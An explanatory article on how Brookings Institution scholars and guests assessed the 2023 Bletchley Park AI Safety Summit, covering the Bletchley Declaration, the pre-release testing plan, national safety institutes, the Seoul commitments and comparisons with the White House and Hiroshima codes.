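# Brookings Institution Assessments of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

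## The Bletchley Park summit and the Brookings publications on it

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on artificial intelligence (AI) safety at Bletchley Park, the estate where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of AI. A smaller group of governments and companies drew up a plan for testing new AI models before their release, and Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to do such testing. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

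The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began discussing the summit eleven days after it closed, when the British minister in charge spoke there. Its scholars and their guests have since debated what the summit achieved and what it left out. Much of the debate depends on what governments and companies promised, and the official papers are more modest than some of the speeches about them.

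### Who came, and why the subject was frontier AI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened the summit, and Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, led the work on it. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). GZERO Media (2023), an outlet that covers world politics, reported that they included Chinese vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. President Joe Biden did not attend.

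Before the summit, the government published five objectives on 4 September and a discussion paper on the risks of AI on 25 October. On 27 October, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) released their safety policies. Participants spent the first day of the summit in roundtables on the risks and who should deal with them. On the second day, political leaders met the developers and some civil society representatives to discuss what to do next.

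The organisers limited the summit to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Donelan explained why at the Brookings Institution on 13 November, in remarks printed in its *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023). The G7, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI already had international efforts under way. None of these efforts dealt only with frontier AI, and Donelan wanted to add to them without interfering.

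In practice, the limit was looser than it sounds. Delegates discussed loss of control over AI systems, deliberate misuse, and harms to society such as disinformation, bias and election interference. Donelan led the discussion of societal harms. The delegates disagreed about which risks should come first, and the chair's summary records a range of views. The same disagreement continued at the Brookings event.

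### What the Declaration commits anyone to

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems that could cause harm, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It sets no threshold for computing power or any other measurable property, so a government could not use it to decide which models count as frontier AI. The week after the summit, analysts at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, asked whether governments could agree on technical parameters for the term.

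The signatories accepted that frontier models carry substantial risks, both from misuse and from failures of control, where a system does not do what its makers intend. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They agreed that the risk arises partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers. They also called it critically important to address the more familiar issues of fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight.

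In the agreement, the governments resolved to cooperate on building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", and explicitly allowed for national approaches to differ. They encouraged developers to be transparent in ways that suit the context. They did not promise to pass a law, inspect a model or stop a release, and they created no body to check on progress. The only date in the agreement is 2024, when they hoped to meet again. GZERO Media judged at the time that the agreement amounted to a statement of intent with no means of enforcement, which is hard to dispute given the wording.

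A broad range of signatories endorsed the Declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm, including China, the United States, the European Union, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Donelan counted China's agreement among the summit's main successes, since many commentators had expected the attempt to fail. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

Some of the people at Bletchley wanted to go further. The UK government's summary lists proposals that the delegates put off to later summits:

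- Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course.
- One suggestion was that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe.
- Another was that governments should test models early in training, well before a finished product exists.
- There was talk of official limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users, and of an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

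The delegates also debated open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, without settling whether the gain in transparency outweighs the risk.

### The testing arrangement

The plan for testing is separate from the Declaration and lists far fewer governments. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participating governments are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, together with the European Union. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The document does not list China, any Chinese company, or seventeen other countries that agreed to the Declaration, including India and Brazil.

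Under the summit's statement on safety testing, developers are responsible for devising and running tests, and governments recognise a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate frontier models developed within their borders. Most of the companies listed are American, so most of that government role fell to the United States, although each government remains responsible for protecting its citizens from models built elsewhere. The tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially those that bear on national security, public safety or serious harm to society. They should take place both before and after deployment, though it was the pre-deployment testing that drew attention. Governments also plan to fund their own testing expertise, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where it is safe to do so.

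The participants did not specify practical details such as which models are covered, how long before release testers get them, what kind of access testers receive, or what happens when a model performs badly. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, a TIME report on the closing day, noted that Sunak gave few details when he announced early access for governments.

British officials described the testing arrangement in terms of varying strength, so judging whether the companies kept their word requires first deciding which version they agreed to. In the testing document, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. In the chair's summary, issued the same day, they had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and the companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. A week later, in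 the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported a joint agreement on testing before and after release. By 13 November, Donelan was calling it a landmark agreement.

### Institutes, a scientific report and more summits

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was its AI Safety Institute, which the government called the world's first. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had already begun evaluating models and demonstrated the risks at Bletchley. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Its remit was testing and research, and the summit papers did not give it the power to block a release.

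The United States announced its own institute during the same two days. In GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, an attendee recalled some surprise when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it at the opening session, right after the British announcement. Donelan credited Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in London at the time. The two governments wanted their institutes to work closely together.

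The scientific report had wider backing than the testing plan. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Academics would write it, with advice from a panel of representatives from the participating countries. Every country at the summit welcomed the idea, including China, which was not part of the testing plan.

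South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The Seoul meeting took place in May 2024, and the French one was delayed until February 2025. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced £80 million for AI work with African innovators and institutions, which matters to those Brookings writers who ask what poorer countries gained from the summit.

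### The same week in Washington and the G7

The Bletchley summit competed with other AI initiatives announced in the days before it. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, with safety and security among its aims. *The UK AI Safety Summit*, a review of the week by the consultancy Forrester, points out that the G7 announced its guiding principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day. Both came out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 ran under Japan's presidency. A few days earlier, the United Nations had launched an advisory body on AI, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

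Biden's executive order directs American federal agencies, the Hiroshima code sets voluntary standards for companies, and the Declaration is an understanding among governments. Only the Declaration includes China. The delegates at Bletchley saw the code as a complement to their own work and expected it to set a baseline for leading developers. GZERO Media thought that Biden's order had drawn some of the attention away from Sunak.

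The summit's own effect is hard to isolate because other initiatives came at about the same time. When an American agency began testing models in 2024, or a company published a safety policy, it could have been responding to the order, the code, the summit or all three.

### What Brookings has published

Six Brookings items published between November 2023 and April 2026 bear on the summit, some only in passing. Brookings itself takes no position on it. Its publications carry a notice that each represents only its authors' views, and several contributors work elsewhere.

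The earliest publication is the transcript of a public event held on 13 November 2023. Chinasa Okolo, then a Brookings fellow, interviewed Donelan, then joined Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, on a panel moderated by Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings. The evidence in the transcript is the speakers' testimony. Donelan had organised the summit and Okolo had attended it, so both could describe it first-hand, though Donelan was also assessing her own work.

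TechTank, Brookings's technology podcast, comes out every two weeks. Its episodes just before and after the summit were about other topics. The podcast index Chartable lists an interview with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke on 23 October and a discussion of AI and the coming American election on 6 November.

The most sustained treatment is the Brookings Institution's *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, an article from the autumn of 2024. It uses "Bletchley Park process" to mean the series of summits and the network of safety institutes that grew from them. The evidence is mostly documentary. The authors compare the agreements from Bletchley and Seoul with other voluntary codes, then add their own reading of Chinese motives and of the coming American election. They make a small error in describing the summit as led jointly by Britain and the United States,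 since the official papers name Britain alone as convener and chair.

Bletchley has a much smaller part in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a commentary published on 10 February 2025. Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer wrote it with Andrew Wyckoff and with Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies. They trace the safety institutes back to the summit as part of their argument for governing AI through many overlapping networks, which they support with investment figures and an analogy with how the internet is run.

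Three pieces from 2026 discuss Bletchley in connection with the New Delhi summit. In the Brookings Institution's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a TechTank episode of 17 February, Brooke Tanner interviewed Kerry and Elham Tabassi, both of Brookings, about how the summits had moved away from their initial focus on safety. Their answers are expert recollection and some forecasting. Kerry and Tabassi then took part in the New Delhi summit and reported on it in the Brookings Institution's *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary of 12 March that draws on the summit's declaration and speeches.

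The last publication, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2 April 2026), is a critique based on attendance figures, the conference programme and panellists' remarks. Okolo had left Brookings by then and Sacha Alanoca is at Stanford, so it counts as guest work. Their attendance figures need some care because they differ from other sources. They give 100 for Bletchley, where the British government gives 150, and 600,000 for New Delhi, where Kerry and Tabassi give 300,000.

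The 2024 article discloses that Meta is a general, unrestricted donor to Brookings, meaning its money is not tied to a particular project. According to the disclosure, no donation influenced the findings, and nothing in the article suggests otherwise. Readers should still know about the funding because Meta joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, the article names its Llama models among the frontier systems at issue, and the authors are broadly hopeful about voluntary agreements of the kind Meta had entered.

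## What Brookings speakers and guests said in November 2023

Donelan, Okolo and Bogen, who all spoke at the Brookings Institution event on 13 November, each had a stake in the subject. Okolo had opened one of the summit's roundtables at the organisers' request, and had joined Brookings that August after a doctorate at Cornell on AI in the Global South. Bogen ran a new AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had also sent people to Bletchley. She had previously advised the teams building AI models at Meta, one of the companies in the testing plan.

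The speakers and guests could reliably report who had met and what they had talked about, but not whether anyone would keep a promise. Donelan expected the first new models under the testing plan within six months, so in November she could only report what companies had told her they would do.

### Donelan's case for the summit

When Okolo asked about successes and failures, Donelan listed successes and said there had been no failures to discuss. She emphasized China's participation. In response to critics of the invitation, she said it would be naive to ignore one of the three leading AI nations when the risks cross borders. She said the Chinese delegation had engaged more willingly than she expected, and recalled the EU, the United States and China sharing a stage. In her speech that afternoon, she had also said that Britain and America had a responsibility to compete with China in defence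 of democratic values, but she did not explain how far competitors could cooperate on safety.

Analysts elsewhere disagreed about the value of China's agreement. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it a boon because it gave governments a common language for their shared interests. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, rated it lower because all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time, which weakens that comparison.

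China's presence may also have narrowed the discussion. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Frank noted that the cybersecurity discussion seemed to deal only with criminals and other non-state actors. Officials in Washington worry at least as much about Chinese industrial espionage and state disinformation, but the hosts could hardly raise these concerns without starting an argument between rivals.

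Donelan went further than the written statement on testing, telling the audience that the companies had agreed to let governments evaluate their models before release. Okolo asked whether the new British and American institutes were enough, given how poorly anyone could measure the safety and fairness of advanced models. Donelan said yes and pointed to the British taskforce's money, staff and existing work. These are decent evidence that the British institute could start quickly, but they do not show that its tests would detect what they were meant to detect, which was the difficulty Okolo had raised.

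Donelan wanted more from the companies. Her government had published a catalogue of safety practices before the summit and had persuaded leading developers to publish their own policies, so that outsiders could compare what the companies did with what they could do. She hoped this would start a "race to the top".

A diplomat in the audience asked how Britain meant to enforce any of this globally. Donelan replied that Britain had never advocated a global regulator. She wanted governments to study the risks together, discuss safeguards and keep in close contact with the companies developing the most advanced AI. At home, Britain was asking its existing regulators to apply common principles such as safety, fairness and accountability, which she thought would give businesses the clarity they asked for.

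Roger Cochetti, who writes on technology policy for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, said that businesses welcome regulation largely because it binds their competitors too. The worst position for any company, he said, is to follow rules that its rivals can ignore. He asked how Donelan could assure companies that their competitors would have to follow the same rules if those rules were not global.

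Donelan answered that sceptics had also doubted she could get the countries to the table or obtain anything from the technology companies. She said each country would take a slightly different approach, but the summits would produce common themes. She added that new models were due so soon that there had been no time to wait for every country to legislate.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with a voluntary agreement, but it leaves Cochetti's question open. If testing delays a release by two months, a rival outside the arrangement can use that time to win customers, and the testing plan included no Chinese companies. Frank gives a partial answer in his second CSIS piece, where he argues that customers want safe products and that several early chatbots failed because they produced offensive text. This market pressure works for faults that buyers notice, but it does much less about a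 model that serves its paying customers well and also helps a stranger make a weapon.

### The dispute over the frontier focus

Donelan had defended limiting the summit to frontier AI, saying that this filled a gap in existing international work. Bogen thought the limit was a mistake, though she came away happier than she had expected. The civil society groups at the summit had feared that its organisers would ignore present harms, and said so in a joint statement early on. They were pleased that the discussions acknowledged those harms.

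Bogen still had two complaints. On scope, she said that very simple models can wreck people's lives today, and that smaller advanced models pose some of the dangers people associate with the frontier. Her second complaint was that delegates who accepted the social risks kept proposing technical remedies, chiefly tests of models. As an example, she cited Duke University research on what happened when hospitals introduced software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Much depended on whether the staff who read the alerts accepted the system and understood roughly how it worked, which tests of the software alone would not reveal.

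Okolo's criticism was about data labellers, who tag the images and text that developers use for training, and content moderators, who review harmful material. She had raised their situation in her opening remarks at the roundtable. Much of this work is done in the Global South, on terms she compared to colonial extraction, though some is done in the United States. Developers will need more of these workers as their demand for data grows, so she wanted governments to include labour protections in AI regulation.

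Okolo valued the gathering for bringing governments, companies and civil society together, and she had been able to talk to Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister. She was glad to see countries from the Global South there but thought they needed a much stronger voice, partly for economic reasons. A few large companies control the computing power and, increasingly, the undersea cables on which AI development depends. Microsoft, IBM and Google run laboratories in countries such as Ghana and India, but in their own interests. She therefore wanted governments in these regions to support local developers, with outside help to train them.

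Donelan had described the summit as open, citing the representation of every continent, the inclusion of companies with only about five employees, and the many roundtables her department had held beforehand. Frank's first CSIS piece partly supports her description. He counted nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, among them Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. But none of the nine appears in the testing plan, which supports Okolo's view that attending the summit did not bring much influence. Frank also reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week met separately at the British Library because the organisers had not invited them to the summit.

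Vice President Kamala Harris shared the complaint about scope. In a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day, she asked whether losing health cover to a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an elderly patient. Frank wrote that other critics went further and accused large companies of taking over the idea of AI safety for their own ends. He thought the British had defined a precise subject and made a useful contribution on it, but that policymakers were underestimating the anger of people who disagreed.

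The delegates did discuss societal harms, so Bogen's criticism does not really apply to the agenda, and she partly conceded this. It applies more to what governments agreed to do afterwards, because the main practical result was a plan to test the most capable models.

### A limit at 100 billion parameters

Bogen also doubted that governments could find a workable way to define which models count as frontier models. She told the audience that engineers who face a constraint do everything they can to get around it. If regulation suddenly makes a model with 100 billion parameters much more expensive to build, she said, they will look for one with 99 billion.

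Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If a government required tests and reports for every model with 100 billion or more parameters, a developer could avoid the requirement by training a model with 99 billion. The smaller model should be only slightly less capable, and the developer could probably make up the difference by training it on about one per cent more text. This would take about the same amount of computation, since the computation needed to train a language model is, as a rule of thumb, proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The two models would be about equally capable and equally dangerous, but the rule would apply only to the larger one.

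The figure was Bogen's own illustration, but leaders at the summit had discussed the same problem. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that the closing session covered which levels of capability or complexity make a system dangerous. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) listed designing such "tripwires" among the remaining tasks. Biden's executive order already included one, which required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

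Measuring computation stops developers from avoiding the limit by keeping a model to 99 billion parameters and training it on more text, because the additional text counts towards the total. But a developer can still stop just short of the limit. Bogen also pointed out that some newer training methods need less data, though researchers disagreed about whether scale would remain the main route to better models. If capable models come to need less computation to train, a fixed limit will catch fewer of them. Frank read the order's exemption for smaller models as a sign that the government shared the industry's view that they are inherently safer, a view Bogen plainly did not hold.

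Bogen preferred to start with habits that any developer can adopt, whatever the size of the model: documenting training data, tracking which products use which model, and reporting results for separate groups of people as well as the overall average. She said that very few developers reported results by group. If a system is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the rest, its average is 95%, which hides the problem. Bogen admitted that these practices would not remove every risk, but they would at least help developers notice when a product needed a test that nobody had run.

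### Advice for Washington

Donelan thought the United States was best placed to act on some of these questions because most of the companies are there. Kevin Allison, who runs a consultancy on the politics of AI, asked whether Britain might copy anything from Biden's order, such as its reporting requirements. Donelan didn't name anything, but said the two countries were working together and could each lead on different things.

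Both panellists praised the order. Bogen liked its breadth, since it directed regulators to use their existing powers and called for studies where the government knew too little. She hoped officials would keep to that approach rather than let national security dominate the subject, as she thought tended to happen in international talks. She said the reporting requirement for large models, an example of this emphasis on national security, had come "a little bit out of nowhere" for anyone outside the national security community.

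Okolo found the order surprisingly robust. She thought that it and the White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force, formed a good foundation for regulation. But she worried that the government would keep producing orders and strategies without ever regulating. She did not elaborate, but orders are easier to undo than laws, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress.

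The panel had some more specific advice too:

- Bogen wanted a federal privacy law to set ground rules for the data that AI companies use. She warned that privacy can conflict with fairness, since a developer whose data leaves some people out has a reason to collect more of it.
- On open-source models, she did not yet know whether the dangers were new or resembled those of any technology with several uses. She wanted both camps to explain their concerns in detail, and welcomed the order's instruction to a Commerce Department agency to gather evidence.
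- On the 2024 elections, she borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Producing false information was already easy, and the harder part was distributing it. She was therefore more interested in helping voters to recognise authoritative information than in detecting AI-generated material.
- Okolo was uneasy about American efforts to attract AI specialists from abroad. She feared that African, Asian and Latin American countries would train people only to lose them, as already happens with medical staff.

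Bogen did not expect international agreements to settle such matters. Few governments or companies give up power or flexibility unless circumstances are dire, she said, and international discussions easily lose touch with the people a system affects. She did see one clear use for a summit, as a deadline for everyone. The executive order, long-awaited White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, and the G7's Hiroshima code all came out in the same week.

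Cuéllar agreed that the summit had spurred governments to act, whereas the Lowy Institute commentary held that Biden had "effectively pre-empted" it with his executive order. Neither they nor Bogen cited anyone who had worked on the order, so the only evidence for either view is the timing. The evidence that the summit acted as a deadline is stronger for the companies' safety policies, because the British government had asked for those beforehand.

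### Verdicts from other think tanks

The episode list for Brookings' *TechTank* podcast shows no discussion of the summit by Darrell West, Tom Wheeler or Joshua Meltzer, three Brookings scholars of technology policy, so the podcast can't be used to compare their views with Okolo's.

Cuéllar gave the warmest review, calling the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" a week after it closed. Like Okolo, he stressed the value of the meetings themselves. Many of the ministers held newly created posts and were meeting their counterparts for the first time, and he thought the trust they built might matter as much as the commitments. But he credited Britain with getting China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a commitment on testing before release. They had agreed only to the Declaration, so his verdict rests partly on a deal that was much smaller than he believed. He disclosed that Carnegie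 staff had argued for the scientific panel and the testing commitment, and had helped sketch out the idea of an AI institute.

Frank was more measured in his CSIS review. He described the Declaration as a statement of intent and the two institutes as a major tangible result. A policymaker familiar with the various international talks had told him that binding global rules were unlikely any time soon. He too made the testing plan sound firmer than it was, writing that seven leading laboratories had committed to having their next models tested at the British institute.

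The Lowy Institute commentary was the harshest of the three, and the most accurate about who had joined the testing plan. It dismissed the Declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" containing nothing that governments had not already accepted elsewhere. It conceded that the testing plan could have more substance if Britain got it working in time and won real cooperation from the companies. It also raised the question of what would happen with China and the Chinese companies, which is close to what Cochetti had asked Donelan.

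## The 2024 Brookings analysis of the agreements and safety institutes

Joshua Meltzer and Paul Triolo's Brookings Institution article on the "Bletchley Park process" came out on 4 October 2024, eleven months after the Bletchley summit, and was updated three days later, according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Unlike the speakers of November 2023, they could consider a second summit, the safety institutes that several governments had opened, and a new set of promises signed by sixteen companies. The article appeared a month before the American presidential election and four months before the Paris summit.

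Triolo, a guest author at Brookings, is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and holds an honorary post at the Asia Society's centre for China analysis, so the article's guesses about Beijing draw on some expertise.

### The case for a network

Meltzer and Triolo start with what governments had already done at home. The European Union had passed its AI Act, which imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The White House had secured voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Chinese regulators had issued rules on generative AI in 2023, and in September 2024 they published a framework that Meltzer and Triolo place somewhere between the European and American approaches. Meltzer and Triolo think the summits could build on these measures toward a largely voluntary agreement on how to assess and reduce the risks of advanced models, and on how to check what companies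 do about them.

The 2024 Brookings analysis argues for a network mainly because of speed. Developers keep releasing stronger models, some of which anyone can download, and international cooperation probably can't keep up, the analysis argues, unless it is "nimble, iterative, and networked". The Bletchley Park process has national institutes that work together, regular meetings to review progress, and a place for companies and researchers. If a new model has an unexpected ability, one institute can write a test for it and share the test with the others without waiting for a diplomatic conference.

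Meltzer and Triolo's argument about slow institutions concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report on AI risks. They never discuss a treaty body. They object that the climate changes slowly compared with AI, and they want a "more iterative and perhaps less formal approach" to assessing the risks. They describe the IPCC's assessments as annual, but their objection is stronger than that suggests, because a full assessment takes between five and eight years and governments approve the summary line by line.

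The objection applies less clearly to Bengio's report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback. The report serves the same purpose as the IPCC's but avoids its slowest procedure, because governments do not negotiate the text. Even so, a yearly report can miss several generations of models, which is presumably why Meltzer and Triolo wanted something quicker.

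Meltzer and Triolo do not think a network of institutes is enough by itself to make AI safer. They say its members must also agree on risk thresholds and on standards for testing models and verifying safety measures. The institutes are not regulators, and in October 2024 they had not yet settled how they would operate or share what they learned. Meltzer and Triolo also say the summits must stay focused on safety. They note that the hosts at Seoul had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and that the governments said little about next steps on either.

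The 2024 Brookings analysis called the process "somewhat fragile", mostly because of politics. Britain's new Labour government supported it. In the United States, the Republican platform promised to revoke Biden's executive order, and the analysis said it was unclear how a second Trump administration would view the summits or China's part in them. It predicted that Kamala Harris would keep funding the work. It also said American legislation would affect whether the voluntary promises became binding. California's governor had just vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, according to the analysis because it covered only the most advanced models. This is similar to Miranda Bogen's complaint about Bletchley.

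### What governments agreed at Seoul

In a video meeting on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in person the next day and issued a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three texts. The eleven parties to the Declaration are the same governments that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley.

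Meltzer and Triolo write that the Statement of Intent "committed signatories to creating an international network" of institutes. The statement's wording is softer, with the leaders expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together, but set no budget or deadline. The institutes did form their network that November, and it now has ten members, according to the British institute (AISI, 2026). Kenya has joined, but Germany and Italy are not on the list.

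The 2024 Brookings analysis calls the safety institutes the most concrete result of the process so far, and its evidence for this is good. Seven countries had set one up. The British and American institutes had agreed to work together, the American one had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the British one had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. This evidence concerns the institutes' capacity, and the analysis does not report what they had found in any model or whether a developer had changed one as a result.

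Meltzer and Triolo also overlook the passage in the Seoul documents that matters most to their argument. They make agreed thresholds a condition of success, yet they look for them only in the companies' promises. In their statement, the ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as a first step towards global standards.

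The case for speed is also weakest for thresholds. Specialists can often agree on methods, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a list of shared practices and open questions that the network has since published. But setting a threshold requires someone to decide how much risk the public should bear and who may stop a profitable product. Governments take years to settle such questions in treaty talks, and they are no easier to settle through a network of institutes. The network can therefore make quick progress on testing but still wait a long time for thresholds that would give the results consequences.

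### Why China did not sign

China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit, but it did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Meltzer and Triolo write that the reason "is not entirely clear", but suggest that Beijing may be reluctant to join arrangements it sees as promoting a Western view of AI governance.

China's absence from the Declaration has a simpler explanation. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list but invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The Declaration came out of the leaders' session the day before. India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia did not sign it either, and nobody takes that as a sign of their views on Western values.

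The ministers' statement fits the conjecture better. China attended the meeting that day and is listed among the participants in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). But it is not among the 27 countries that issued the statement. China therefore seems to have declined something at Seoul, though perhaps not the document Meltzer and Triolo mention, and we can only guess why.

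They also speculate about Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They call Beijing's approval "likely a trial balloon", a way for regulators to see what happens when a leading Chinese company joins such a pledge while the government stays out. They cite no official or document for this, or for the approval itself. It is plausible that a Chinese AI company would ask its government first, but Zhipu could also have wanted to look trustworthy to foreign customers, and regulators may simply have had no objection.

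### The companies' promises compared

The sixteen companies include the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The policy archive AGORA holds the original text under the same title.

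Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. In it, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose those thresholds, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it will not develop or release the model.

Meltzer and Triolo summarise this as a promise not to deploy models that exceed the thresholds, which leaves out the role of safeguards. A developer might find that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a risk its framework classes as intolerable. If it adds filters that block such requests and judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model without breaking its promise. But the developer itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. Home governments have a say in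 the thresholds only "as appropriate".

Two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply, so it is hard to share the hope expressed in the 2024 Brookings analysis that the thresholds hold out "the promise of a globally harmonized approach".

The 2024 Brookings analysis also judges the Seoul promises less specific than two earlier sets. The first is the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023) and eight more made that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The second is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The table compares all three sets on four points. Red teaming means deliberately trying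 to make a model misbehave.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House commitments (July 2023) | Hiroshima code (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Yes, by insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats"; no list of dangers to test for | Yes, by insiders and outsiders; five areas, including weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | Yes, as one of several kinds of testing; seven areas, adding threats to democracy and chain reactions |
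| Labelling of AI-made content | Yes, for audio and images; no method given | Yes, for audio and images, by watermark or origin data, with a tool for checking | Yes, where technically feasible, with a tool for checking; also labels for AI systems themselves |
| Public reporting | Yes, on abilities, limits and suitable uses, plus a safety framework | Yes, a report on each major new model, including test results and effects on fairness | Yes, a report on each major new system, also covering human rights |
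| Risk thresholds | Yes, set by each company in advance | None | None, but a general rule against systems that pose "substantial risks" |

Meltzer and Triolo are right about the level of detail, but they illustrate it by saying that the two earlier texts include red teaming, watermarking and transparency reports, which could easily suggest that the Seoul text leaves these out. The companies affirmed all three in the opening paragraphs of the Seoul text, where they listed eight practices that match the eight headings of the White House commitments in the same order and nearly the same words. The Seoul text omits the detail under those headings. In July 2023, for instance, the companies had promised to limit access to the numerical weights of unreleased models to staff who need it for their jobs, but at Seoul they promised only to invest in protecting the weights.

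The Seoul text covers a broader range of models than the July 2023 promises, because it includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as models that exceed them. The July promises about particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a new model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without having to red-team it. The companies that joined in September used a different test, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model stronger than the company's own best.

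The three texts also differ in who made the promises. Named companies made the White House and Seoul commitments, while the Hiroshima code is a request in which the G7 governments "call on" organisations to take certain actions. Meltzer and Triolo call it an OECD code, but the G7 leaders issued it (G7, 2023). The mistake is understandable because the code builds on the OECD's AI principles and the OECD later took on the reporting.

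The texts are similar because they share a source, the White House commitments. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry and colleagues explain that these commitments became the basis for the Hiroshima code, and the eight matching headings show that the Seoul text drew on them too. The fact that all three documents call for red teaming therefore largely reflects the spread of one American list rather than a broad international consensus.

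### The 2025 paper on networks

Kerry, Meltzer and their two co-authors published the paper on the day the Paris summit opened. It grew out of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a joint project of Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies that holds regular discussions with officials from seven governments. The four therefore help run one of the networks they recommend, and they mention their roundtables in the paper.

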